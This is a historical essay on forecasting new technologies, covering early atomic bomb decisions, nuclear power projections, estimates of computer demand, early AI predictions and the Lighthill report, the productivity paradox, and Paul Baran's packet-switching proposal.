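Groups in New York and Paris confirmed in March 1939 that fission releases neutrons, on average about two and a half per split. A chain reaction was now possible in principle, but a bomb still looked unlikely. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without sustaining a chain reaction. Only 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. A pile of natural uranium might produce power if graphite slowed the neutrons, but a slow reaction in a bomb would blow the uranium apart before much of it had split. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, notes that physicists who imagined a bomb at this stage were thinking of tons of natural uranium. Bohr and the French team thought such a bomb unlikely for many years, and Weart thinks they were entirely correct about the device they had in mind.

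Szilard and Fermi, by then both in New York, disagreed about what to do in the meantime. By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. They had the same evidence but were guarding against different errors, Fermi against raising a false alarm and Szilard against overlooking a real danger.

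Early in 1940 Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, asked a fellow refugee there, Rudolf Peierls, what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Fission produces neutrons throughout the lump, but they escape only through its surface. As a sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Below the critical mass, too many escape and the chain reaction dies out, while above it each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. If the number of fissions doubles each time, about eighty generations are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram, and with fast neutrons all eighty take less than a millionth of a second.

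Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass the previous autumn without putting any numbers in it. He and Frisch now assumed that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before causing a fission. This gave a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. For metal weighing 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the mass is (4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15, or about 600 grams. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* suggested about a kilogram as a suitable size for a bomb.

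This changed the question from whether an aircraft could carry tons of uranium to whether a factory could separate about a kilogram of one isotope. Frisch and Peierls thought the cost was "certainly not prohibitive" and that the explosion would equal 1,000 tons of dynamite. They also warned that if Britain waited for proof of a German bomb, it would be too late to start, because separation would take months even in the best case. German physicists might already have had the same idea, since all the relevant data were in print.

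Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, nearly eighty times theirs, and attributes the error to their overestimating how readily a neutron splits the nucleus. The true radius is only about four times what they calculated, but mass rises with the cube of the radius. In an earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed nonetheless judged their analysis fundamentally sound. They had named the critical size as the one uncertainty and proposed settling it by separating a small sample. An aircraft can carry 46 kilograms too, so the correct figure would also have changed thinking about a bomb, although it might have deterred a country at war with little industry to spare from pursuing one.

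The memorandum went to Tizard, who asked the physicist George Thomson to form a committee, later code-named MAUD. Frisch and Peierls could not join it because they were refugees, so Thomson made them consultants. The MAUD Committee (1941) recalled starting with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 its members had concluded that ten kilograms would produce an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

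### Washington, 1939 to 1941

The American government heard about fission early. In March 1939, within weeks of the discovery reaching New York, Fermi briefed the Navy, which asked to be kept informed. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, the Army and Navy declined to fund Szilard that summer. He and two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, then got Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, which warned of "extremely powerful bombs" and of German interest in uranium. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) reports that the financier Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning.

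Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and it met on 21 October. Szilard and Teller, who were there, remembered the Army's representative objecting that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied that if so, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. The physicists came away with a promise of $6,000 for graphite and other materials.

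The money did not arrive until February 1940. Szilard later complained that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and that spring. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account published in 1945, lists the later sums. Columbia University got a $40,000 contract in November 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in all, when the budget for one radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was already several million dollars.

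Vannevar Bush took over the uranium work in June 1940 as head of the new National Defense Research Committee. He and his deputy James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, wanted weapons that would be ready for the war they expected the United States to join. In the spring of 1941 Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, complained that Briggs was too slow, and Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* concluded that fission was unlikely to have military importance within two years, but that the country could not risk letting an enemy use it first. The committee did not expect a bomb before 1945, and discussed only a bomb that used slow neutrons. In July a second committee, with more engineers, reviewed the work and could promise no immediate applications. Compton later recalled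 that the government came close to dropping fission from the war programme that summer.

A draft of the MAUD report reached Bush and Conant within days of the second review. It gave them a specific design, a quantity of material and a date. Marcus Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States later that summer to find out why earlier British papers had produced no response. He learned that Briggs had locked them in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then visited Lawrence in California, and in September Lawrence and Compton made the case for the bomb to Conant in Chicago.

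Bush went to Roosevelt without waiting for another American study. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he met the president and Vice-President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, summarised the British findings and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research, but to come back before building anything on an industrial scale. Compton's third report, dated 6 November (National Academy of Sciences, 1941), put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50–100 million. Roosevelt sent his written approval on 19 January 1942.

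### Was the delay reasonable?

Until the spring of 1940, it was reasonable for a minister to spend little on a bomb, because the best advice available favored waiting. Even Szilard told Briggs, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), that nobody could yet forecast with any assurance whether a large uranium and graphite pile would work. Fermi said the same year that there was little likelihood of an atomic bomb. Smyth reports that the experiments of spring 1940 left the chain reaction unproven but "still further from being definitely disproven".

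The government could have put off larger spending while still funding the measurements that would have helped it decide, but it took four months to find $6,000 for them. According to Szilard, Briggs dissolved an advisory group in June 1940 because Congress might investigate if the government spent half a million dollars on foreigners' advice and got nothing. That fear is rational for an official, who would be blamed much sooner for funding a project that failed than for passing over one that would have worked.

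Caution is a weaker defence after March 1940. By then Peierls's formula was in print, and American experiments had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that fissioned with slow neutrons. Nobody in Washington asked for a calculation applying the formula to uranium-235. American officials were also in touch with the MAUD Committee from autumn 1940. Bush and Conant acted within three months of receiving a persuasive case. Briggs's failure was probably the worst, because he kept the case from people who could have judged it.

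The sceptics' estimates turned out better than the enthusiasts' in several ways. Compton's range was very wide, which was appropriate given how little was known, and it contained the true value, while the British figures were all too low. His first committee was right to expect no bomb before 1945, and the work took four years rather than the two MAUD had predicted. Everyone underestimated the cost. The project cost about $2 billion, around half of it for separating uranium, so separation cost at least ten times Compton's estimate. Roosevelt made his first commitment on figures that were too optimistic about time, material and money, and he might have hesitated if he had seen the true ones.

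### Germany decides against a bomb

German physicists had started early, with army support, in Berlin, where Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission. By February 1942 scientists working for the Army Ordnance Office put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, close to Compton's range. But the Army had asked whether the work would soon produce a usable weapon, and when the answer was no, it handed most of the project to a civilian research council. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, who said the work would take years and asked for only modest sums. Speer later wrote that he dropped the idea of a bomb that autumn, after the physicists told him not to expect anything for three or four years.

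Compton had also told Washington to expect bombs in three or four years if it made every effort. Since the forecasts were so similar, the two countries probably decided differently because of the resources each had and how long each could wait. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, in factories that no enemy could bomb. Germany was already short of labour and materials, and its war ended two months before the American test. Historians still argue about how well Heisenberg understood the physics of a bomb and how much he wanted to build one. But given the information Speer had, the decision looks sound, even though Germany never got the most important weapon of the war.

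Germany and the United States misjudged each other's progress towards a bomb. The Germans thought they were ahead, and Heisenberg, in British captivity, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. The Americans thought they might be behind, and the alarm about Germany that launched their project was mistaken. Gosling writes that Allied fears lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944 found Germany little nearer to a bomb than at the start of the war.

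### Dating the Soviet bomb

American leaders made the opposite mistake about the next country to build a bomb. In July 1948 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, reported that the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, some ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second. The agency was still giving the same two dates on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

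The analysts had few sources inside the Soviet Union and gave great weight to its apparent shortage of uranium ore. They did not know how much ore the Soviets had obtained from captured German stocks and new mines in eastern Europe, or that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked under Peierls at Los Alamos, had given them the design of the American plutonium bomb. Even a reasonable analyst could not have known some of this. But their interval was still too narrow, since it left out the truth, and the large gaps in their evidence were a reason to widen it.

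People who reasoned from the science made better estimates. In September 1944 Bush and Conant told the Secretary of War that a country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 and took four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had suggested it could take as many as twenty years, partly because he thought Soviet industry and ore were poor. Bush was much closer, although he would misjudge the long-range rocket in 1945.

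The estimate did less harm than it might have because the government did not rely on it completely. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker on the new Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a system to detect foreign nuclear tests from radioactive dust in the air. On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft over the north Pacific picked up debris from a Soviet test, and President Truman announced the test twenty days later.

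### "Too cheap to meter"

Strauss is better known for the opposite kind of error. In September 1954, as chairman of the commission, he told science writers that it was not too much to expect their children to have electricity "too cheap to meter". His son and his biographer have said that he was thinking of fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which the commission was then researching in secret. But he did not mention fusion in that passage, and listeners took him to mean the fission power stations that the commission was promoting. A historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also concluded that he more likely meant fission. Strauss was describing a distant hope rather than a construction plan, and many engineers in the industry expected nuclear power to match the cost of coal at best.

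On either reading, Strauss ignored most of what people pay for in electricity. A pound of uranium holds far more energy than a pound of coal, but even cheap fuel needs an expensive power station, as well as wires, transformers and repair crews. If fuel made up a quarter of a household's bill, free fuel would cut the bill by only a quarter, and the company would still have reason to meter usage. Strauss had heard a warning of this sort. Badash and colleagues note that Szilard described the prospects of fission to him in January 1939, and that Szilard then expected bombs but doubted that nuclear power would pay.

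### A thousand reactors

The larger overestimate came once nuclear power was an established industry. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission projected that the United States would have about 1,000 reactors by 2000. The country had 104 in operation that year. They supplied about a fifth of its electricity, so the technology had worked, but the planners had overestimated how many reactors anyone would want at the price.

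Slower growth in demand explains much of the gap. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it every decade, and utilities planned as if this would continue. At that rate, demand would have grown more than sixfold between 1973 and 2000. After the 1973 oil shock, fuel became more expensive, customers used electricity more carefully and growth fell to under 3 per cent a year, so demand only doubled. A thousand reactors of a million kilowatts each, running 70 per cent of the time, would have generated about 6,100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, whereas the country generated about 3,800 billion from all sources in 2000. The planners assumed that rapid growth would last longer than it did, but they calculated its compound effect correctly, which people usually underestimate (the exponential growth bias).

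Slower demand alone would have cut 1,000 reactors to roughly 320. Costs and delays probably explain most of the remaining difference. In the mid-1960s manufacturers sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, so the prices planners saw were lower than the cost of building a reactor. Plants that utilities started between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the first estimates, even before interest. Designs got larger before builders had learned from the previous ones, and regulators changed the safety rules during construction. Building times stretched to ten years or more, and since a utility borrows most of the money before it sells any power, the high interest rates of the 1970s made every delay more expensive.

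Demand for new reactors in the United States had already fallen by March 1979, when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made things worse. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for three decades. The Atomic Energy Commission was not a neutral forecaster, because the law required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

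## Computers: market estimates, early AI and the productivity delay

A modern computer keeps its instructions in memory alongside its data, so it can change jobs by loading a different program. The first large electronic machines, Britain's Colossus of 1944 and the American ENIAC of 1945, could not do this, so operators had to re-route cables and set switches by hand for each new task. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing*, trace the stored program to a 1936 paper in which Turing, an English mathematician, described a single machine that could carry out any calculation a clerk could do by rote. Nuclear planners overestimated demand for a machine that mainly produced electricity, but the first people to estimate demand for computers had a different difficulty, because nobody could list everything a computer was for.

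### Watson's five computers and Olsen's home computer

Thomas Watson senior, who ran IBM until 1956, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. His biographer Kevin Maney searched Watson's speeches and papers and the press of the time, and found no record of the remark. The IEEE Computer Society prints it in a biography of Watson with the note "probably apocryphal". It would have been a reasonable short-range forecast, since by Copeland and Proudfoot's timeline, which counts the converted ENIAC separately, the world had five working stored-program computers at the end of 1949.

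The estimate of five computers attributed to IBM's Thomas Watson senior probably comes from his son. At IBM's annual meeting on 28 April 1953, Thomas Watson junior told stockholders about the 701, the company's first production computer for scientific work, which rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. IBM had taken a paper plan of the machine to some 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and received 18. The figure of five therefore applied to one model and one sales trip, and Watson mentioned it because it had proved too low. His memoirs give slightly different figures, 11 firm orders and 10 likely ones. By May 1965 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* was reporting that the IBM chief had once estimated the whole American economy's demand at five computers.

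IBM did underestimate its market, but it built the machine anyway. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, Watson senior asked the country's political leaders how IBM could help, and they wanted a fast computer for military calculations, according to IBM. Costs then rose so much that IBM had to double the rent, and History of Computer Communications quotes the younger Watson's "total amazement" when customers paid it. IBM sold 19, mainly to the government, military installations and aircraft makers, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 21st*. It expected to sell about 50 of its next, cheaper machine, the 650, but made nearly 2,000.

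Ken Olsen, co-founder and president of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), is supposed to have told a futurists' convention in Boston in 1977 that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. The quotation scholar Shapiro found no record of the remark from around 1977. In *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, O'Toole (2016) traced the version in a popular 1984 anthology of expert blunders to an interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee. O'Toole (2017) reported that other researchers had since found earlier printings, including some in *Creative Computing*, a magazine Ahl had founded. Much of the evidence may therefore come from Ahl, who had a grievance. He had proposed that DEC sell a personal computer, and he remembered Olsen telling a company meeting that he saw no reason for anyone to want one at home.

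Olsen said he objected to a central computer running the household. Snopes accepts this explanation, noting that people at the time often imagined houses in which a computer controlled the lights, planned the meals and monitored the refrigerator. Olsen's family had used computers at home, where his wife played Scrabble on a time-sharing machine. But this does not refute Ahl's story. If Ahl remembered the meeting correctly, Olsen stopped a product by withholding support, which matters more than anything he said at a convention.

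A clearer underestimate is a remark attributed to Olsen in *Business Week* around 1983, though O'Toole, who found the attribution, had not checked it against the printed page. According to the remark, the personal computer would "fall flat on its face" in offices because people there exchange files and so need a larger machine that several of them can use at once. Users did want to share files, but they soon did so by connecting personal computers in networks, and DEC was left with the minicomputers that Olsen had been defending.

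### One machine for the whole country

Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, is on record making the estimate that legend attributes to Watson. He directed the National Physical Laboratory near London, where Turing designed a stored-program computer called the ACE. In April 1946 Darwin asked the laboratory's parent department to back it, at a cost of £50,000 to £100,000. In a memorandum that Copeland and Proudfoot reproduce, he reasoned that the machine would be so fast and switch between problems so easily that very possibly "one machine would suffice" for all of Britain's needs.

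Darwin was trying to get a computer built, so he wasn't dismissing the technology. He was right that the machine was feasible but underestimated demand, and there was already some evidence against his view. At the March meeting of his executive committee, the head of the mathematics division said that a copy would cost only about a quarter as much as the original, but that nobody would need one. The minutes also record a letter from the Ministry of Supply saying it might eventually want a similar machine of its own for armaments research. By 1958, Darwin's laboratory alone had operated three computers descended from Turing's design.

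The mathematician Douglas Hartree, who was at that meeting, told the committee that the ACE would open up "completely new ranges of problems" and that the Americans would dominate the field if Britain didn't build it. Yet the computer salesman Vivian Bowden recalled Hartree telling him, around 1951, that the three machines then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need. LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree and LEO* gives another version, dated 1950, in which Hartree allows for a fourth machine in Scotland. Bowden's account dates from 1970, so the wording is uncertain. Hartree also helped the catering company Lyons with LEO, the first computer to do routine office work, so he did see new uses for computers.

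*Howard Aiken on the Number of Computers Needed for the Nation* (Cohen, 1998) examines the views of an American computer designer at Harvard. In 1952, Aiken said that "originally one thought" half a dozen large computers in research laboratories would meet the whole country's needs, a belief that was out of date by then. He still doubted that one design could serve everyone. In 1956 he said it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever met if a machine for solving differential equations had the same basic logic as one for a department store's bills. But Lyons had been doing office work since 1951 on a computer derived from a scientific machine.

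All these estimates were far too low. Cooper (1968), in *Computer Science*, put the number of stored-program computers in the world at about 20 in 1950, 10,000 in 1960 and 70,000 in 1968. On these figures, the number doubled about every thirteen months in the 1950s.

### Counting the calculations people already do

Darwin's arithmetic was sound if the amount of calculation stayed fixed. He thought the machine would work about 100,000 times as fast as a man. If Britain had employed 10,000 people just to calculate, one machine would have done their year's work in about five weeks, so the country would not have needed a second.

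But people had been doing only the calculations worth a clerk's wages. If a calculation costs a thousandth as much and people do five thousand times as many, they spend five times as much in total. They will also attempt calculations that no number of clerks could have finished in time. Bowden, by then Lord Bowden, made this point in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1966). He compared the computer with the printing press, which did more than speed up the carving of letters on an obelisk, and said that computers were changing "the type of thing we can do". He thought the need for computing was almost doubling every year.

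In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained why even inventors have trouble seeing such uses:

- New technologies arrive in a primitive state, and their early performance is a poor guide to what they will do after years of improvement.
- Their value often depends on other inventions. Lawyers at Bell Laboratories were at first reluctant to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephones, and it had little until engineers had good optical fibre.
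- People design a technology for one problem and later discover others. The steam engine began as a pump for flooded mines.
- People fit a new device into the system they already know. Guglielmo Marconi thought of radio as a telegraph for places that wires could not reach, such as ships, and did not foresee broadcasting to the public.

Rosenberg's examples are mostly technologies that succeeded, so they cannot show how often an unpromising device finds a great use. But they explain why all the early computer estimates were too low. An estimate built from a list of known uses counts the unknown ones as zero, so it will be too low for a technology with many uses still to come, however carefully the forecaster adds up the list.

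The faults of early computers also made low market estimates look sensible. IEEE Computer Society's *Bertram Vivian Bowden* describes the market around 1950, when the Manchester firm Ferranti hired Bowden to sell computers. People assumed that only qualified mathematicians could operate them, and Bowden feared that users would spend more time on repairs than on calculations. A customer could take two years to buy one. People who expected few customers for these reasons were assuming that computers would not improve, the same mistake Pickering made about aeroplanes.

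A low estimate can also help bring about the result it predicts. Bowden told the Lords that around 1952 British atomic energy officials had responded to his sales pitch by offering to buy one computer if Ferranti could "build half a dozen and sell four abroad". Meanwhile, the American atomic energy authorities were discussing specifications with manufacturers daily. Bowden attributed more than half of the American industry's success to government support, though he had an interest in saying so and also acknowledged IBM's wealth and larger home market. He did describe one British success. About 1949 Ben Lockspeiser, a senior science official, saw the half-understood machine at Manchester University and told a local firm to build one to its designer's specification. Bowden believed the paperwork took another five years.

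### Thinking machines in ten years

While businesses were finding uses for computers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that the machines would soon match human thought. They had helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found valuable. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

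None of Simon and Newell's predictions came true by 1968, but the first two came true nearly thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Critics don't agree on a date for the music prediction. Psychologists came to use many computer models, but most of their theories never took that form.

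They had extrapolated from small problems, but for many problems the work required grows much faster than the problem's size. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means considering 30⁴ positions, or 810,000. Looking eight moves ahead means considering 30⁸, or about 656 billion, which is 810,000 times as many. A program that plays a passable game at shallow depth may therefore be far below a champion's strength.

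### The Lighthill report

This combinatorial explosion was central to James Lighthill's case against AI. Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, made that case in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, though he thought the results of both had been disappointing. He was much harsher about attempts to join the two by building general-purpose robots. He wrote that no part of the field had produced discoveries with the major impact that researchers had promised.

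The council withdrew money from most AI research, and only a few British universities kept substantial groups. The robotics project at Edinburgh, one of the most advanced in the world, ended. Many accounts attribute these cuts to Lighthill's report, but the historian Jon Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had given Lighthill initial guidance. The report may have supplied reasons for a decision that officials already favoured.

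Lighthill's verdict was largely fair as a description of the programs of 1972, but it was wrong as a forecast. Computers later recognised speech, translated languages, identified objects in photographs and beat the best human chess players. The combinatorial explosion still makes exhaustive search impractical, but successful programs learned which possibilities to ignore, many of them from data instead of from rules their designers wrote. Those methods needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1973. More money for Edinburgh would probably not have produced them in that decade, although it would have kept skilled people in the country. In 1983, largely in response to Japan, the British government reversed course with the Alvey Programme, a £350 million effort in advanced computing that it shared with industry.

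### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982, with a ten-year plan to leap ahead of IBM. Earlier generations of computers had used valves, transistors and successive kinds of integrated circuit. The fifth would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The planners wanted between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. Early descriptions also promised machines that could converse, interpret pictures and translate between languages with 90 per cent accuracy.

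By 1992 the ministry had spent about ¥54 billion, a little over $400 million. Its engineers had built working parallel machines that reached the lower end of the speed target, and had trained a generation of researchers. But the machines could not converse or translate as promised. Hardly anyone wanted to buy them, and the ministry gave the software away. The machines depended on specialised hardware and an unusual style of programming, while companies all over the world were paying to make ordinary microprocessors faster every year.

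Other governments had already responded as if Japan would succeed. Britain had the Alvey programme, and in 1983 the American defence research agency started its Strategic Computing Initiative, planning to spend up to a billion dollars over a decade. Japan did not take the lead in AI, but both programmes paid for useful computing research.

The Japanese planners of the Fifth Generation project were broadly right about what computers would be able to do, but wrong about the date and the method. Critics called the project a commercial failure in 1992, and they were right about its products. But machines can now translate, converse and interpret pictures, and they use large numbers of processors in parallel, as the planners expected. They gained these abilities mostly by learning from examples, with little help from the logic programming that the ministry had funded.

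### Everywhere but in the statistics

By the 1980s leaders could see that businesses were buying computers in large numbers, but the effect on the economy was harder to see. In a July 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, but only about half as fast over the next two decades, when firms adopted computers on a large scale.

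Part of the explanation was that computers still made up only a few per cent of the nation's capital, so at an ordinary return they could not have added much to growth. Statisticians also had trouble measuring output in banking, insurance and other services, which bought many of the computers. The accounts hardly reflected the convenience of withdrawing cash at midnight, for example.

The economic historian Paul David offered a third explanation, delay, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric light had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in factories. The motors' share passed one half only around 1920, roughly four decades after the first power stations opened. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage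 points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors made them much more productive. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned long overhead shafts that drove every machine by belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. But owners had little reason to tear down a sound steam-powered factory, so much of the change had to wait until new ones were built.

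David himself warned against taking the parallel too literally. The economist Jack Triplett objected in 1999 that the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electricity had, so the two need not spread on the same timetable. Studies of individual firms support the argument better. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as their cost suggested. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times greater, which fits a delay while firms reorganised.

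### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into an accounting model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and develop software. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work, but national accounts miss much of the asset it creates because nobody sells that asset. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity while firms are building up the asset quickly.

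Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. It moves ten of them to reorganising the business around computers for two years, and their work is worth what it costs. In the third year they return to production, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 15 per cent. Leaving out the computers themselves, the accounts look like this:

| Period | Workers producing goods | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including the new asset |
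|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 | $10 million |
| Year 3 | 100 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the firm is creating as much value as before, and then rises by 28 per cent. The later figure is also wrong, because the firm now produces its goods using a $2 million asset that the accounts do not list. If using that asset for a year is worth $500,000, inputs have risen by 5 per cent, and the true gain in efficiency over the starting point is about 9.5 per cent rather than the measured 15 per cent.

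Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate the missing assets, measuring how much more investors would pay for a company than its recorded capital could explain. When they included the assets tied to computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. The estimate depends on investors having valued the companies sensibly.

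American productivity growth recovered to nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, then slowed again. Solow had been right about the statistics of 1987, but a chief executive who concluded from them that computers did not raise productivity would have given up eight years before the recovery. In 1996, similar statistics showed productivity falling year after year in many service industries, despite heavy spending on computers and healthy profits. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought this implausible and concluded that the figures understated growth. That September, he persuaded colleagues who feared inflation not to raise interest rates. Later data showed that productivity growth had already begun to accelerate.

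Greenspan could check the productivity figures against profits, wages and prices. A leader who has only disappointing early figures for a technology, including AI, cannot tell from them whether productivity will rise. Spending on reorganisation lowers measured output at first whether or not the reorganisation later succeeds, so the early figures for a future success and a costly mistake can look the same.

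## The internet: refusal, late conversion and the telecoms boom

Paul Baran, who devised the method the internet uses to carry data, had once underestimated computers. In 1949 he was a young technician at the company building the Univac, an early American commercial computer. Over lunch, his older colleagues calculated that even if orders doubled and doubled again, they would sell only a dozen machines. Baran left the company, convinced that computers had no future. He said in an oral history, O'Neill's *An Interview with Paul Baran* (1990), that the experience taught him never again to underestimate what technology could do with enough work. In the 1960s he tried to convince older engineers at the telephone company that his method would work.

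### Circuits and packets

In 1960 a telephone call occupied an unbroken path of wires and switches until somebody hung up. The voice travelled as a continuously varying, or analogue, signal, and every link added noise that the next amplifier boosted along with the voice. To limit this noise, AT&T, which had a monopoly of American long-distance calls, never sent a call through more than five switching centres. It arranged the centres in a hierarchy so that calls could reach the whole country in so few steps. Losing a few big centres would therefore cut off everyone who depended on them.

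In Baran's network, the sender's equipment turns speech, text or data into ones and zeros and cuts them into blocks of 1,024 bits, each labelled with its destination. A switch passes each block to a neighbouring switch and keeps a copy until the neighbour confirms that the block arrived intact. If no confirmation comes, the first switch sends the copy by another route. Blocks from the same message can take different routes and arrive out of order, so the receiving equipment sorts them. Each switch also restores the ones and zeros to full strength, so a message can pass through dozens of links without losing quality. The British computer scientist Donald Davies had the same idea independently in 1965, at the laboratory where Turing had designed the ACE, and named the blocks packets.

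Telephone engineers made their service reliable by making every part nearly perfect. If a path has 20 links in a row and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole path works only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). But three separate paths of that quality, failing independently, would all be down at once only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a network with spare paths could use cheap, unreliable parts. Baran simulated attacks on networks shaped like a fishnet. He told Wired that if a network had about three times the minimum number of links, an enemy could destroy half its switching points or more and the rest could still reach one another.

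Baran's network contradicted what telephone engineers knew from experience. When he described it at AT&T's headquarters, one of them asked whether he really meant to open the switch in the middle of the conversation, which would cut the caller off on a telephone circuit.

### Baran's proposal

In 1959 Baran had joined RAND, a non-profit research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. RAND's simulations showed that a Soviet attack on American missile bases would also knock out long-distance telephone service, even if no weapon was aimed at the telephone network. A president who might lose the means to order retaliation would be tempted to fire first. Baran first proposed relaying short teletype messages between ordinary radio stations. The generals told him this might be enough for the president, but they needed far more capacity to command their troops.

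Baran then designed the packet network and presented it around the country, giving 40 or more briefings, according to History of Computer Communications' *Paul Baran*. The useful critics gave reasons for their objections, and he answered them. When they said that blocks of data would never find their way, he had colleagues simulate the routing. He also designed a switching point on paper to show that it would not need a huge computer, as critics had claimed. By August 1964 his answers filled eleven volumes. All were unclassified, partly because he thought the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union had a similar network.

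A year later, in *Recommendation to the Air Staff Development of the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (1965), RAND's president asked the Air Force to pay only for research and development, starting with perhaps $5 million. He admitted that success was uncertain and said the money would buy "an option on lead time at minimum cost". RAND estimated that a full network for 100,000 simultaneous users would cost $60–100 million a year. The armed forces were then spending between $500 million and $3 billion a year on communications, and nobody had a more exact figure. The request was sensible because it let the Air Force find out whether the network would work before deciding how much of it to build.

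The Air Force and the committee it set up to check Baran's plan both supported it. But the Department of Defense ruled that any long-distance network belonged to its new Defense Communications Agency. Baran thought the agency had no digital engineers and no enthusiasm, and was almost certain to botch the job. In 1966 he and Frank Eldridge, a former RAND colleague who now advised on such spending at the Pentagon, agreed that the agency should not get the money. "I pulled the plug on the whole baby," he told Wired. He feared that if the agency failed, people would say for ten years that they had tried packet switching and it hadn't worked. Hülsmeyer's failed trial at the Hook of Holland had harmed radio detection in the same way.

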